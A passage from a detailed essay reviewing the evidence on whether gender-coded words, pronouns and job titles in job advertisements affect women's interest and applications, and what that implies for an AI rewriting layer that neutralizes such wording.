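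Under the equation, an advertisement with no gendered words scores −0.144, which is slightly feminine, although 100W would classify the same text as masculine. One weakly feminine word cancels about 20 weakly masculine ones. Hu and colleagues derived these weights from an earlier score based on word counts and word associations, not from readers' reactions, and the equation explains only 47% of the variation in that earlier score. The method suggests how many words of each type to use but doesn't rewrite the text, so a person has to choose the words and check that the advertisement is still accurate.

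### Recent work with language models

Since then, researchers have begun to measure how other software responds to a text instead of counting words, as Korkmaz and colleagues did with the matching engine they used to train AutoRefine. In principle this is an improvement, because it measures an effect of changing the text. But the candidate profiles from Hacker News did not state gender, so the researchers assigned one to each profile at random. Random labels have no connection to how candidates describe themselves, so the gender results from that dataset can't show whether a rewrite helps women. Although an automated rating found no decline in text quality, Korkmaz and colleagues warn that the new descriptions may contain factual errors. Such errors would conflict with the second premise, which requires the rest of the meaning to survive.

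*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* studies how six small language models respond to gendered wording. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, drafted 40 job postings, half agentic and half communal, and one of the researchers edited them and checked them against the 2011 lists. The postings are very heavily coded. About a third of the words in the first one, for a senior sales strategist, match the masculine list, compared with around 1% in real advertisements.

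When the models played recruiters, they rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. For women, the average was 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones. For men, the averages were 6.85 and 7.11, and the difference was not statistically significant. The job titles also differed between the two sets and might explain some of the gap for women, but a gap of 0.69 remained when the models were given only the descriptions.

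The models also played job seekers and rated their interest in the postings, which is closer to what the first premise claims about women. When playing women, they gave agentic postings 8.35 and communal ones 8.47, again not a significant difference. The paper warns against treating these answers as predictions of human behavior, so a result in either direction would be little evidence about real women. Even so, the audit it recommends to employers begins by scoring each posting's vocabulary against such lists.

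Studies of résumés rely on similar material. *Before a Human Reads the Name* used gender-coded phrases from pools generated by a language model, and the researchers did not validate them with human raters. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) counted words from the Munich lists behind FührMINT in German résumés written by language models, and found no general difference between those for men and those for women. The models may have treated both alike. But if the count matched stems as loosely as FührMINT does, false matches such as mentions of driver's licenses could have hidden a real difference.

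### The circularity

A word score that a rewriting layer has reduced to zero has the same weakness as PolicyMem's pass rate. The score is calculated without any data from readers, so it improves whether or not women respond to the words.

Optimizing against a word list can also make the list less informative. When people write advertisements without a tool, masculine words may go along with an aggressive tone, so counting them gives a rough indication of the tone. A rewriter can remove the words and keep the tone. In the Bristol advertisement, changing "competitive pay" to "good pay" doesn't affect how masculine the job sounds, while changing "a competitive salesperson" to "a salesperson who crushes rivals" makes it sound more masculine. A word counter scores both edits as the same improvement, because each removes one masculine match and neither "crushes" nor "rivals" is on the list.

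Borchers and colleagues recommend checking such systems against independent measures of bias. A second word list would be a weak check if it came from the same research as the first. Researchers would get a much better check by showing women and men the original and rewritten advertisements without saying which is which, asking how appealing the job is, and separately confirming that the pay, duties and requirements are still correct. None of the systems described here has passed such a test, so the evidence for the second premise shows that software can find and replace listed words, but not that it can recognize the wording that puts women off.

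## Whether changing the words changes who applies

The third premise is that removing masculine-coded words changes who applies for a job. The 2011 experiments could not test it, because the students only rated advertisements. Since then, researchers have asked people about their intentions, tracked inquiries on a recruiting platform and edited a live advertisement. Some found a clear gain, others found almost none, and one team estimated an effect in the opposite direction.

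### What counts as a replication

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new people. For example, *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women’s anticipated ostracism* follows a preregistered plan to repeat a 2011 experiment by Stout and Dasgupta on masculine pronouns. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials or measurements, such as applications instead of ratings.

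A direct or conceptual replication fails if the original effect does not appear, and is partial if the effect appears in only some conditions or groups. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original finding if the sample was large enough to detect the effect. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the new materials may be a poor test of it.

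*Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?* (Seong and Parker, 2023) is, by its own description, the closest study to the original. It was designed to replicate the 2011 result and extend it to new companies. Masculine wording had the effect on women for start-ups but not for established firms, so the replication was partial. This complicates the original finding, because the 2011 advertisements seem to resemble those of established firms more than those of start-ups. The masculine advertisement for an engineering firm, for example, described the firm as "dominant".

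A significant effect in one condition but not in another is weaker evidence than it seems that the effect differs between them. Suppose the gap in women's ratings was 0.4 points for start-ups, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.2 points for established firms, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Only the gap for start-ups would be significant, but both results would be consistent with a gap of 0.3 for both types of firm. To show that the type of firm matters, researchers have to test the difference between the two gaps.

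### Intentions and choices

In *Sounds like a fit!*, Hentschel, Braun and colleagues (2020) tested invitations to career development programs that prepare people for leadership in Germany. They predicted that masculine wording would put women off only when the recruiter was a man.

In their first experiment, 163 female students watched a video of a recruiter describing a program, then rated their intention to apply from 1 to 7. When the recruiter was a man, they averaged 2.63 after masculine wording and 3.36 after feminine wording (d ≈ 0.47). When the recruiter was a woman, they averaged 3.02 and 2.78, which did not differ significantly. Averaged over male and female recruiters, wording had no significant effect.

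The videos also differed in more than their wording. The actors used a higher, softer voice in the feminine version and a deeper, tougher one in the masculine version. The sponsor's name also changed, from the "Andrea Reichle foundation" in the feminine version to the "Andreas Reichle foundation" in the masculine one. Some of the effect may have come from the delivery, which a rewriting layer can't alter.

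The second experiment avoided the problem of voices by putting the text in speech bubbles next to a photograph of the recruiter. The 261 female employees averaged 3.48 for masculine wording and 4.00 for feminine wording (d ≈ 0.26, p = .049). This time the recruiter's gender made no detectable difference to the effect. Hentschel and colleagues then split the women at age 40, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. The pattern from the first experiment reappeared among the 90 younger women. With a male recruiter, their intentions averaged 3.50 for masculine wording and 4.80 for feminine wording, and with a female recruiter there was no significant gap. Older women showed no significant effect with either recruiter. But 90 women across four versions is only about 22 per version, so the age pattern needs to be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

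These experiments are partial conceptual replications. They share a weakness with the 2011 studies, which is that the two versions described different programs. One program offered analytical skills and sought very assertive people, while the other offered interpersonal skills and sought people with team spirit. Wording had no significant effect on men's intentions in either experiment.

*What Job Would You Apply To?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In its experiment, 5,679 people in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru compared pairs of advertisements for the same job. Describing the required skills in neutral instead of masculine-coded terms made people around 40 percentage points more likely to select an advertisement.

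This does not mean that 40 more women in every hundred would apply. When two advertisements offer the same job, even a slight preference can settle the choice, so most women may choose one version even if the wording would not affect whether they apply. Job seekers rarely see two versions of the same advertisement side by side, and if they did, they could apply to both.

The neutral wording also made the job more attractive to men by about the same amount. If men and women really responded equally, an employer would get more applicants but the same share of women. Leaving the skills out reduced interest, so a rewriting layer that deleted masculine-coded requirements without replacing them could make the advertisement worse for everybody.

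### Inquiries on a recruiting platform

Castilla and Rho (2023) studied job seekers' behavior in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*. Their first study covered 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 US job postings over two years, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* reports that the job seekers sent recruiters more than 590,000 inquiries. The researchers gave each posting a femininity score based on its words, then tested whether women were more likely than men to inquire about postings with higher scores.

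When the score rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a woman inquired, compared with a man, rose by only 0.3%. If 300 of every 1,000 people who inquire about a job are women, a relative increase of 0.3% would add about one woman. If the figure means percentage points, it would add three. Raising a posting's score by two standard deviations would double these numbers, but most rewrites would change it by less.

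This study did not randomize the wording. Postings with more feminine words may differ in other ways that appeal to women, and Castilla and Rho controlled for several factors but can't have controlled for everything. Such differences would probably make the effect look larger than it is. An inaccurate gender-coding score would make it look smaller, and the German comparison of four tools gives good reason to doubt that any score measures gender-coding well. But even if better measurement tripled the estimate, it would still be below 1%.

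In their second study, an experiment, Castilla and Rho recruited 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them a link to a part-time job as a research project assistant. About 1,500 clicked. The researchers randomly assigned these people to a masculine, feminine or neutral posting, and to a recruiter named John, a recruiter named Jennifer or no named recruiter. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on women's probability of applying.

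The relevant sample is therefore the 1,500, not the 2,500. If half of them were women, about 250 women saw each kind of wording. With application rates from 20% to 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings would be 7 to 9 percentage points. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect of 4 points, which many employers would welcome. It is a failed conceptual replication with limited precision. The case against a substantial effect depends more on the platform data, which are far more precise but not randomized.

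### One firm's advertisement, before and after

He and Kang (2025), in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity of applicant pools*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. Their intervention is also the closest to what a rewriting layer would do, because they replaced masculine words with neutral synonyms instead of feminine ones. Their four studies had 37,920 participants, but most were applicants in an observational dataset.

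That dataset contains 576 advertisements and records of 32,834 applicants from a large public company in Canada. The researchers scored each applicant's first name by how typically male it is. Kang and He explain in *A fair hiring hack*, an article for managers, that both men and women with more typically male names were more likely to apply to advertisements with more masculine language.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that women made up 41% of applicants for advertisements with below-average masculine wording and 34% for those with above-average masculine wording. But the advertisements were for different jobs. Employers use slightly more masculine words for jobs in male-dominated fields, so a gap in this direction would exist even if no applicant cared about wording. The pattern for names held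 when the researchers looked only at male-dominated jobs, which partly addresses this problem, though "male-dominated" still covers many kinds of work.

The most important evidence is from a large Canadian investment firm that repeatedly advertised one entry-level job, which had historically attracted mostly men. In January 2019, the researchers changed the advertisement with the help of the firm's personnel staff, who checked that the content stayed the same. "Passion for capital markets", for example, became "interest in capital markets". Masculine words fell from 1.52% to 0.6% of the text and feminine words rose from 0.61% to 0.89%, but raters didn't perceive the new version as more feminine.

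Between September 2015 and October 2019 the job drew 3,503 applicants. The researchers used first names to classify 19.3% as women, 65.3% as men and the rest as unknown. Kang and He report that the proportion of women rose immediately by "approximately four per cent" and stayed higher for the ten months they followed. They probably mean percentage points, such as a rise from 18% to 22%. If they mean a relative increase, the gain is less than one percentage point.

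A before-and-after comparison is weaker than randomization because it cannot separate the effect of the edited advertisement from the effects of anything else that changed in January 2019. The firm might have visited more universities that year or hired a recruiter with better contacts among female students. A competitor might have stopped hiring. Employers who agree to edit their advertisements to increase diversity may well be trying other measures at the same time. The season could matter too, since the period after the edit covered only January to October.

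If the firm had shown each visitor one of the two versions at random, all these influences would have affected both groups equally. Even alternating the versions from month to month would have helped. Without randomization, the researchers could have compared the job with a similar job at the same firm whose advertisement stayed the same.

The timing counts in the study's favor, because a gradual increase in women's interest in finance would not normally produce an immediate jump. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, more men as well as more women applied after the edit. Better wording could explain that, but so could a change in the job market or in how the firm promoted the vacancy.

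The size of the gain is also uncertain. The earlier version of the research had 22 months of data before the edit and 10 after it. If applicants arrived at a steady rate and decided independently, the margin of error on a four-point gain would be about 3 points in either direction. Ordinary month-to-month variation would make it wider. The research also covers only one edit to one advertisement, however many people applied.

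He and Kang followed up with a randomized experiment on 790 people, focusing on those who had worked in male-dominated industries. Each person read either the original or the edited advertisement under an invented company name. Women who considered being a woman an important part of their identity found the edited version more appealing and said they were more likely to apply. Women who identified less strongly with their gender showed no difference. Among men, the edit appealed to those who identified weakly with being men and made no significant difference to the others.

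This is a partial conceptual replication, but the pattern among women should be treated with caution. The researchers had made predictions about differences among men and didn't expect this one among women. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the earlier version, which had nearly 700 participants, the edited advertisement made women more likely to apply whether their gender identification was low, average or high.

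In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) count the live test among the main strengths of the research because laboratory effects do not always reappear in more complicated settings. That is a fair point, but they also credit the new wording with reducing the gender gap in applications, which the design can't establish by itself.

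### An estimate with the opposite sign

The largest dataset does not support the 2011 claim. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender and racial segregation* (Hu, Denier and colleagues, 2024) compares language scores for 28.6 million UK advertisements from 2018 to 2023 with the share of women working in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The scores include one for "gendered psychological cues", based on an expanded version of the 2011 list.

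Fields with more women had advertisements with more feminine cues. This could mean that wording affects who works in a field, or that employers choose wording to match the people already there. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of wording on the workforce, the relationship reversed, and one step toward feminine cues on a scale from 0 to 100 went with a fall of 0.260 percentage points in women's share of workers (95% interval −0.505 to −0.016). Family-friendly cues, such as mentions of parental leave and flexible work, went with a rise of 0.313 points.

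They used an instrumental variable to separate the two directions of influence. An instrumental variable shifts the supposed cause, here the wording, but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the number of words in the advertisement, which seems a doubtful choice. Long advertisements may come from larger employers or describe more skilled jobs, and the share of women in those jobs may differ for reasons unrelated to wording. The researchers also used length as the instrument for each of the six kinds of language they studied, in separate models. Length can't influence the workforce only through psychological cues and also only through family-friendly ones, so at least some of the models must be wrong.

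The outcome is also only loosely related to premise 3, because a workforce consists mostly of people hired in earlier years and Hu, Denier and colleagues had no data on applications. Their result is therefore poor evidence that feminine wording drives women away. But it also does not confirm the 2011 finding, despite the large dataset.

The table lists the studies with the label each one earns.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Result for women | Label |
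|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seong and Parker | Masculine wording, by type of firm | Job appeal | Effect for start-ups only | Partial replication |
| Hentschel and colleagues | Masculine or feminine wording | Stated intention | Effect depended on recruiter, then on age | Partial conceptual replication |
| *What Job Would You Apply To?* | Masculine or neutral skills | Choice between paired advertisements | Up about 40 points, similar for men | Successful conceptual replication for appeal, but not for women's share |
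| Castilla and Rho, platform data | Natural differences in wording | Inquiries | Up 0.3% per standard deviation | Observational study, not a replication |
| Castilla and Rho, experiment | Masculine, neutral or feminine wording | Applying | No significant effect | Failed conceptual replication, imprecise |
| He and Kang, investment firm | Neutral edit, before and after | Women's share of applicants | Up about 4 points | Positive conceptual replication, not randomized |
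| He and Kang, survey experiment | Original or neutral edit | Appeal and stated likelihood of applying | Effect for strongly identified women | Partial conceptual replication |
| Hu, Denier and colleagues | Natural differences in wording | Share of workforce | Lower with feminine cues | Observational study, not a replication |

### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that the 2011 advertisements contained far more coded words than real ones do, in which case studies of realistic wording should find smaller effects. This fits the platform data well but not the investment firm's results. The firm's edit reduced masculine words by 0.92 percentage points, about a ninth of the 8.25-point contrast in 2011. If the effect were proportional to the number of coded words, the edit should have produced a Cohen's d of about 0.03 to 0.05. Women's share of applicants rose from 18% to 22%,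 which is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.14 using a standard conversion from odds. Either a few prominent words cause most of the harm, or something other than wording contributed to the increase.

The results depend more on whether a study measured stated interest or behavior. Every experiment that asked people for ratings, intentions or choices found an effect on at least some women. Of the studies that recorded what job seekers did, only the one at the investment firm found a gain large enough to matter in practice, and it wasn't randomized. Castilla and Rho ran the only experiment here that both randomized coded words and recorded behavior, and they found no significant effect. One would expect these results if wording slightly changes how people feel about a job, while pay, location and the need for work decide whether they apply.

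The way researchers ask about wording may also affect the answers. In He and Kang's pilot study, people saw examples of masculine words and said how they would react to them in an advertisement. More than half of the women and about a third of the men said they would be less likely to apply. By contrast, none of the students in the 2011 experiments named the wording as an influence. Seeing the examples first gave people in the pilot study an obvious reason to say that such words matter.

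The type of job may also explain why results differ. Hentschel and colleagues draw on signaling theory, which holds that people who know little about an employer infer the rest from whatever they can observe. Wording would then matter more for an unknown start-up than for an established firm, as Seong and Parker found. Castilla similarly points out, in MIT Sloan's summary, that job seekers learn about employers from employee reviews on websites such as Glassdoor. But this theory does not fit the large investment firm well, since applicants could presumably find out about it easily.

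Another difference is that the investment job attracted few women, whereas women were more interested than men in the research assistant job, whatever the wording. If wording matters only in male-dominated jobs, that could explain both results. However, in the 2011 study, wording affected male- and female-dominated jobs about equally. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, also found a large increase in women's applications in business and management, but they made job titles gender-fair rather than changing coded words.

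The studies also differ in what replaced the masculine words, and the relevant comparison for the salesperson's advertisement is with neutral wording. Like the 2011 studies, the German experiments had no neutral version, so feminine words may account for part of the effect. Kang and He prefer neutral replacements because, like Gaucher and colleagues, they worry that feminine ones could count against women who don't fit the stereotype. Their survey experiment suggests that removing masculine words can be enough to make a job more appealing to at least some women. Castilla and Rho tested masculine, feminine and neutral wording and found no significant differences, but they had too few participants to detect small ones. Cheryan and Muragishi list the choice between neutral and feminine replacements as an open question.

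Publication bias could also make the average published effect too large, because researchers may publish experiments that find an effect and abandon those that don't. Castilla and Rho did publish a null result, but they had an unusually large dataset. A small student experiment that found nothing would be much harder to publish.

Researchers planning a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, have tried to find such experiments. In *Request for Published and Unpublished Studies on the Impact of Gender Cues*, posted by SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, they ask for dissertations, unpublished manuscripts and raw data, which is the right way to look for missing null results. But the request covers job titles, pronouns, pictures and diversity statements as well as coded words, and its examples of outcomes are ratings such as job appeal and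 intention to apply. A meta-analysis of that material would bear on the first premise only if it reported coded words separately, and on the third only if it also included studies of actual applications.

The partial replications found the effect in different groups: women considering start-ups, younger women with a male recruiter, and women who identify strongly with their gender. These effects could all be real, since none of the teams tested the other teams' conditions. But a researcher who checks four separate subgroups has about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant result even if wording has no effect on anyone. Any of these patterns would be much more convincing if a second team predicted it and then found it.

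### The size of effect that the evidence supports

The evidence supports a small effect of heavily coded wording on stated interest. The 2011 experiments and the second German experiment, in which the voices did not differ, found effects of about d = 0.24 to 0.42. The true effect is probably toward the lower end of that range or below it, and is likely smaller still for ordinary advertisements.

A reasonable estimate is that neutralizing an ordinary advertisement raises women's share of applicants by between zero and one percentage point. The platform data suggest a figure near the bottom of that range. The investment firm's gain of about 4 points is a plausible upper figure for a male-dominated job whose advertisement has more masculine words than usual, but it needs a randomized test. These estimates are a judgment based on studies with different designs, not a formal calculation, and a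 good experiment could change them considerably.

If an advertisement attracts 200 applicants, 60 of them women, a gain of one percentage point means 62 women in a pool of the same size. An employer would not notice this among the normal variation between vacancies. An experiment would need about 33,000 applicants for each version of the wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 31%. It would need more if applicants to the same advertisement tend to resemble one another. Detecting a rise from 18% to 22% would take about 1,600 per version, which a large employer or a job site could manage.

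## Gendered grammar and job titles are a different intervention

Employers can bring gender into an advertisement by asking outright for a man or a woman, or by using masculine grammar for everyone, such as "he" for an employee of either gender. They can also use gender-coded words such as "competitive", which the 2011 experiments tested. The evidence on explicit requests and pronouns is stronger than the evidence on coded words, so combining them makes the case for a rewriting layer look better than it is. Writers on the subject often treat all three as versions of one thing. For example, *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women’s anticipated ostracism*, which reports an experiment on pronouns, describes masculine-coded words as another form of gender-exclusive language.

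### One advertisement written three ways

Suppose an employer starts from a neutral sentence: "We are hiring a sales representative, who will visit customers and write quotes."

| Change | New text | What a woman might infer | What an editor must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "We are hiring a male sales representative, who will visit customers and write quotes." | The employer will probably reject her | The employer's hiring rule as well as the text |
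| Masculine grammar | "We are hiring a sales representative. He will visit customers and write quotes." | The writer pictured a man, or follows an old convention | One pronoun |
| Gender-coded word | "We are hiring a competitive sales representative, who will visit customers and write quotes." | The job involves rivalry, and perhaps mostly men do it | The description of the job |

A woman who doesn't apply for a job advertised for a "male sales representative" may be avoiding a wasted application, so her decision isn't evidence that the word "competitive" would have put her off. Deleting "competitive" may also remove accurate information about the job, whereas replacing "he" with "they" removes none. A tool based on the 2011 word lists would flag only "competitive", because neither "male" nor "he" is on them.

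In languages that give job titles a gender, readers can't always tell whether an employer who uses a masculine title, such as the Spanish "abogado" (lawyer), wants a man or is following grammatical convention.

### Explicit requests for men or women

Through the 1960s, American job advertisements commonly appeared under separate headings for men and women, as Schlager Group's *Segregated Employment Ads* recounts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned advertisements that stated a preference for one sex, with some exceptions. In 1973, Bem and Bem tested explicit wording and found that the separate columns also discouraged people from pursuing jobs advertised for the other sex. A column for men is a very strong cue, and later researchers could observe what happened when such cues disappeared from real advertisements.

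Kuhn and Shen (2023), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, studied a job board in the Chinese city of Xiamen. Employers could fill in a "preferred gender" field, and about a quarter did, requesting men and women in roughly equal numbers. On March 1, 2019, the board removed the field from every advertisement without warning. Kuhn and Shen compared applications to the same advertisements before and after the removal, using 116,725 advertisements and more than three million applications.

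Many more people applied for jobs that had requested the other gender, and employers contacted a surprising number of them. Women's share of call-backs rose by 61% for jobs that had requested men, and men's share rose by 146% for jobs that had requested women. These percentages are large partly because the starting shares were small. In the 2021 version of the paper, which put the increase for women at 63%, women's share rose by 3.0 percentage points, from about 4.8% to 7.8%, and men's rose by 9.9 points, from about 6.8% to 16.7%. The change appeared within a week and lasted at least six months, but it barely affected the most segregated jobs, such as driver, electrician and nurse.

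The job board deleted only the field, so any coded words in the text remained. The study is therefore good evidence about explicit requests, but it provides none about removing "competitive".

In spring 2005, Austria's equal-treatment ombud told employers and newspapers that stating a gender preference in a job advertisement was illegal. *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity* (Card, Colella and Lalive, 2025) reports that over 40% of vacancies on the country's largest job board had stated one, and that the rate fell below 5% within a year. The paper uses earlier advertisements to predict which later vacancies would have requested a man or a woman, and compares the change in hiring for those vacancies with the change for vacancies unlikely to have stated a preference. Employers hired more women for jobs probably aimed at men, and more men for jobs probably aimed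 at women. The paper found no effect on firms' survival, employment or average wages.

The Austrian study therefore measured an outcome that none of the experiments on coded words did. But readers' responses to the advertisements may not explain all of the effect. Kuhn and Shen point out that caseworkers at the Austrian employment service recommended these vacancies to job seekers partly on the basis of the requested gender. Caseworkers who no longer saw a request for a man could have started sending women. Austria's equal-treatment law also covered promotion and pay, so employers were under pressure to change more than their advertisements.

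### "He" against "he or she"

In 2011, Stout and Dasgupta reported that women expected more exclusion at a workplace when its job description used "he", "him" and "guys" instead of "he or she" and "employees". Rosenberger and Claypool repeated the first of their three experiments in 2023, using the original descriptions and preregistering their predictions and methods. They calculated that they needed 172 women for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest original effect, and analyzed answers from 176, compared with 92 in the original experiment.

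The direct replication supported all four predictions. On seven-point scales, women expected to be excluded more after the masculine description (an average of 5.08) than after the inclusive one (3.34, d = 1.16). After the masculine description, they also expected to be less motivated at work (3.63 against 4.65, d = 0.73) and to identify less with the job (3.31 against 4.71, d = 1.13). They judged the masculine description far more biased toward men (d = 2.02). These effects are much larger than the 0.24 to 0.42 found for coded words and job appeal.

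Readers seem to react differently to gendered pronouns than to coded words, and a reader can resent an obvious "he" without reacting to "challenge" or "lead". The women in the replication noticed the pronouns, since they rated the description 6.15 on a scale where 7 meant that it favored men. The students in the 2011 experiments never mentioned the coded words.

The effects may also be inflated because, as Rosenberger and Claypool acknowledge, masculine pronouns are now rare enough that some participants could have guessed the hypothesis and adjusted their answers. Another of Stout and Dasgupta's experiments gives some reassurance. They secretly filmed women in a mock interview, and the women's expressions became more negative as the interviewer used masculine language. Expressions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but the experiment had only 88 women divided among three conditions.

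In two experiments, Stout and Dasgupta also included a neutral version, which the 2011 studies of coded words lacked. Women responded to neutral terms such as "employee" much as they did to "he or she", so the masculine pronouns apparently caused the harm. Replacing "he" is therefore easy to defend, but it would affect few current advertisements, and neither team measured whether women applied.

### Gender-fair titles on a German job platform

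Most German job titles have a grammatical gender. "Entwickler" is the masculine word for a developer and "Entwicklerin" the feminine one, but employers traditionally use the masculine for everyone, a convention called the generic masculine. Gender-fair forms such as "Entwickler:in" combine the two.

Linguists disagree about how people understand the generic masculine. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read a sentence about a group, such as social workers, and judged whether a sentence mentioning "the men" or "the women" could follow it. When the first sentence used the generic masculine, people accepted "the men" more readily and more quickly. Critics reply that readers may be reacting to a grammatical mismatch rather than picturing men. Either way, the experiment can't show whether women apply for fewer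 jobs.

Gorny and colleagues worked with Workwise, a German job platform, to test directly how job titles affect applications. Between September 2021 and November 2022, Workwise randomly gave each eligible advertisement a masculine or a gender-fair title when it posted the advertisement on partner websites. The rest of the text stayed the same. The trial covered full-time jobs in three categories, and the analysis included 1,898 advertisements.

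Gorny and colleagues report about 50% more applications from women in business and management, but no significant effect in marketing and sales, in IT and development overall, or in the three categories combined. The simple averages in the table come from a model without control variables in *Online Appendix for The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026).

| Category | Advertisements | Women's applications per ad, masculine title | Women's applications per ad, gender-fair title | Change |
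|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 701 | 4.90 | 6.49 | +32% |
| IT and development | 648 | 3.15 | 3.05 | −3% |
| Marketing and sales | 549 | 7.53 | 5.72 | −24% |
| All three | 1,898 | 5.03 | 5.13 | +2% |

The gain in business and management is given here as 32% instead of the headline 50% because the headline figure comes from a Tobit regression, which treats an advertisement with no applications as if its true value might lie below zero. The researchers compared the estimated gain of 2.4 on that underlying scale with the actual average of 4.9 applications. This overstates the increase, because actual applications can't fall below zero. A model designed for counts, with full controls, gives a ratio of e^0.233 ≈ 1.26, or 26% more applications, with a 95% interval from about −1% to 61%. A gain of a quarter to a third is therefore a better estimate than a half, and would still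 be large for a change of three characters.

Gorny and colleagues also surveyed 178 people with hiring experience, who on average expected gender-fair titles to attract more women and fewer men. The trial found no significant drop in applications from men in any category. Subtracting women's applications from the total gives about 8.9 applications from men per advertisement with masculine titles and 8.3 with gender-fair ones. These results don't support fears of a large drop, but they can't rule out a small one.

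### How much one category out of three can prove

The researchers registered the trial before collecting data. AEA RCT Registry's *Gender-Fair Framing of Job Titles* (2021) lists the three categories and includes the question of whether effects differ among them, so the researchers didn't search through dozens of groups for a result. But they did not predict in the registration which category would respond. With three independent tests, the risk of at least one false positive is about 14%. The p-value for women's applications in business and management was about 0.046, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

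The registered primary outcome was also different, because it measured women's share of applicants rather than the number of women who applied. In business and management, the share rose from about 46% to 51%, but the increase was not statistically significant with or without full controls. According to the registration's power calculation, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in this category, so it would probably have missed a real gain of 5 points.

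Comparing the effect in business and management with the effects in the other fields is a better test of whether it is special. The difference from marketing was significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the difference from IT was not (p ≈ 0.09). Some of the contrast with marketing comes from a drop in women's applications there. Without controls, that drop was about as statistically strong as the gain in business and management, so these averages support the loss nearly as well as the gain. Controls shrink the loss considerably, and both figures most likely contain a lot of chance variation.

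Other results from the project offer some support. Gender-fair titles in business and management drew about 40% more clicks from women. But the clicks and applications came from the same advertisements, so both would rise if the advertisements with gender-fair titles happened to offer slightly better jobs. In a later laboratory study with 136 students, women again clicked more often on gender-fair titles in business and management, but the result was just short of statistical significance. One analysis of the same students also found an effect in IT, which the field trial had not found overall.

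In the field trial, gender-fair titles for IT jobs seemed to help when the employer was not an IT company (p = 0.057). Gorny and colleagues looked at this split only after their planned analyses. They explain the whole pattern by treating the title as a signal about the employer, but they had not registered that prediction, so the same pattern can't be used to test it.

The result is a good reason to run another trial limited to business and management, with women's applications as the registered outcome. If the true gain is 26% and applications vary as much as they did here, about 1,500 advertisements would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For now, the trial doesn't justify changing every title. Across all three categories, gender-fair titles brought 0.1 more applications from women per advertisement (interval roughly −0.9 to 1.1). Del Carpio and Fujiwara likewise found no average effect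 in a Spanish-language experiment.

The trial also contains a little evidence about coded words. Gorny and colleagues counted the agentic and communal words in each advertisement as control variables, using the lists behind the FührMINT decoder. Advertisements with more agentic words did not receive significantly fewer applications from women, and the estimated effect was slightly positive. This evidence is weak because employers chose the words themselves and FührMINT's lists are unreliable. The trial's main results don't justify deleting words like "competitive" either, because the experiment randomized job titles and left such words in place.

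### Titles and views on StepStone

Hetjens and Hartmann used data from StepStone, a recruitment website, to study job titles that employers had chosen themselves. They examined how different forms of gender-sensitive language correlated with the share of an advertisement's views that came from women. The correlation was strongest for titles containing the feminine ending "-in".

The finding is consistent with the extra clicks in the German trial, but it is much weaker evidence of cause. Employers who write "Entwickler:in" may also offer better parental leave, or may use such titles mainly for jobs that already interest women. *Gender-sensitive job titles may affect women's interest in job ads* (2024), a press summary, reports that Hetjens and Hartmann call for follow-up studies to find the cause. A higher share of views from women could also mean that fewer men opened the advertisement, and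 people who view an advertisement may not apply.

Hetjens and Hartmann also describe an analysis by the Swiss agency Jobchannel of 280,000 job titles, in which gender-sensitive titles attracted more views overall. The analysis did not record who viewed them, so it can't show that women were responsible for the increase.

Gender-sensitive forms are politically controversial in Germany, so an employer might care a lot about which one appears under its name. *Worker Sorting and Gender-Inclusive Language in Job Ads* (Adrjan, 2026) registered an experiment to estimate how much workers value non-binary inclusive language and whether this depends on their political views. This comes up less often in English because most job titles have no grammatical gender. A rewriting layer could change "salesman" to "salesperson", but "sales representative" has no masculine ending to replace.

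## What happens when every advertisement is rewritten

The Canadian investment firm edited only its own advertisement. A rewriting layer inside a widely used AI system would also edit other employers' advertisements, and according to premise 4 the gain would remain.

The effect of rewriting some advertisements might not hold when every advertisement is rewritten if there are spillovers, meaning that changing some advertisements affects how readers respond to others. Detecting spillovers requires an experiment that edits many employers' advertisements in the same market.

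### Editing half of a job board

In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised February 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara report such an experiment on Get on Board, a job board for technology workers in Latin America. Companies submitted 2,535 advertisements between April 17 and November 27, 2020, and a computer gave each one a 50% chance of being rewritten in gender-fair Spanish. The board's staff, who already checked every advertisement before posting it, did the rewriting. Where possible, they rephrased sentences to avoid the masculine form. For example, a sentence asking "los candidatos" who met the requirements to send a CV became "send your CV if you meet the requirements". Otherwise they gave both forms, changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o".

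The companies knew about the edits. The board sent a notice for each selected advertisement, explaining that it was considering gender-neutral language for all jobs and had picked this one at random. Advertisements stayed in the study unless companies removed them, and companies removed only 2 of 1,242. This suggests that few companies objected strongly, though staying in took no effort and the edits didn't change what the advertisement said about the job. Nobody told the job seekers, who would naturally assume that each company had chosen its own wording.

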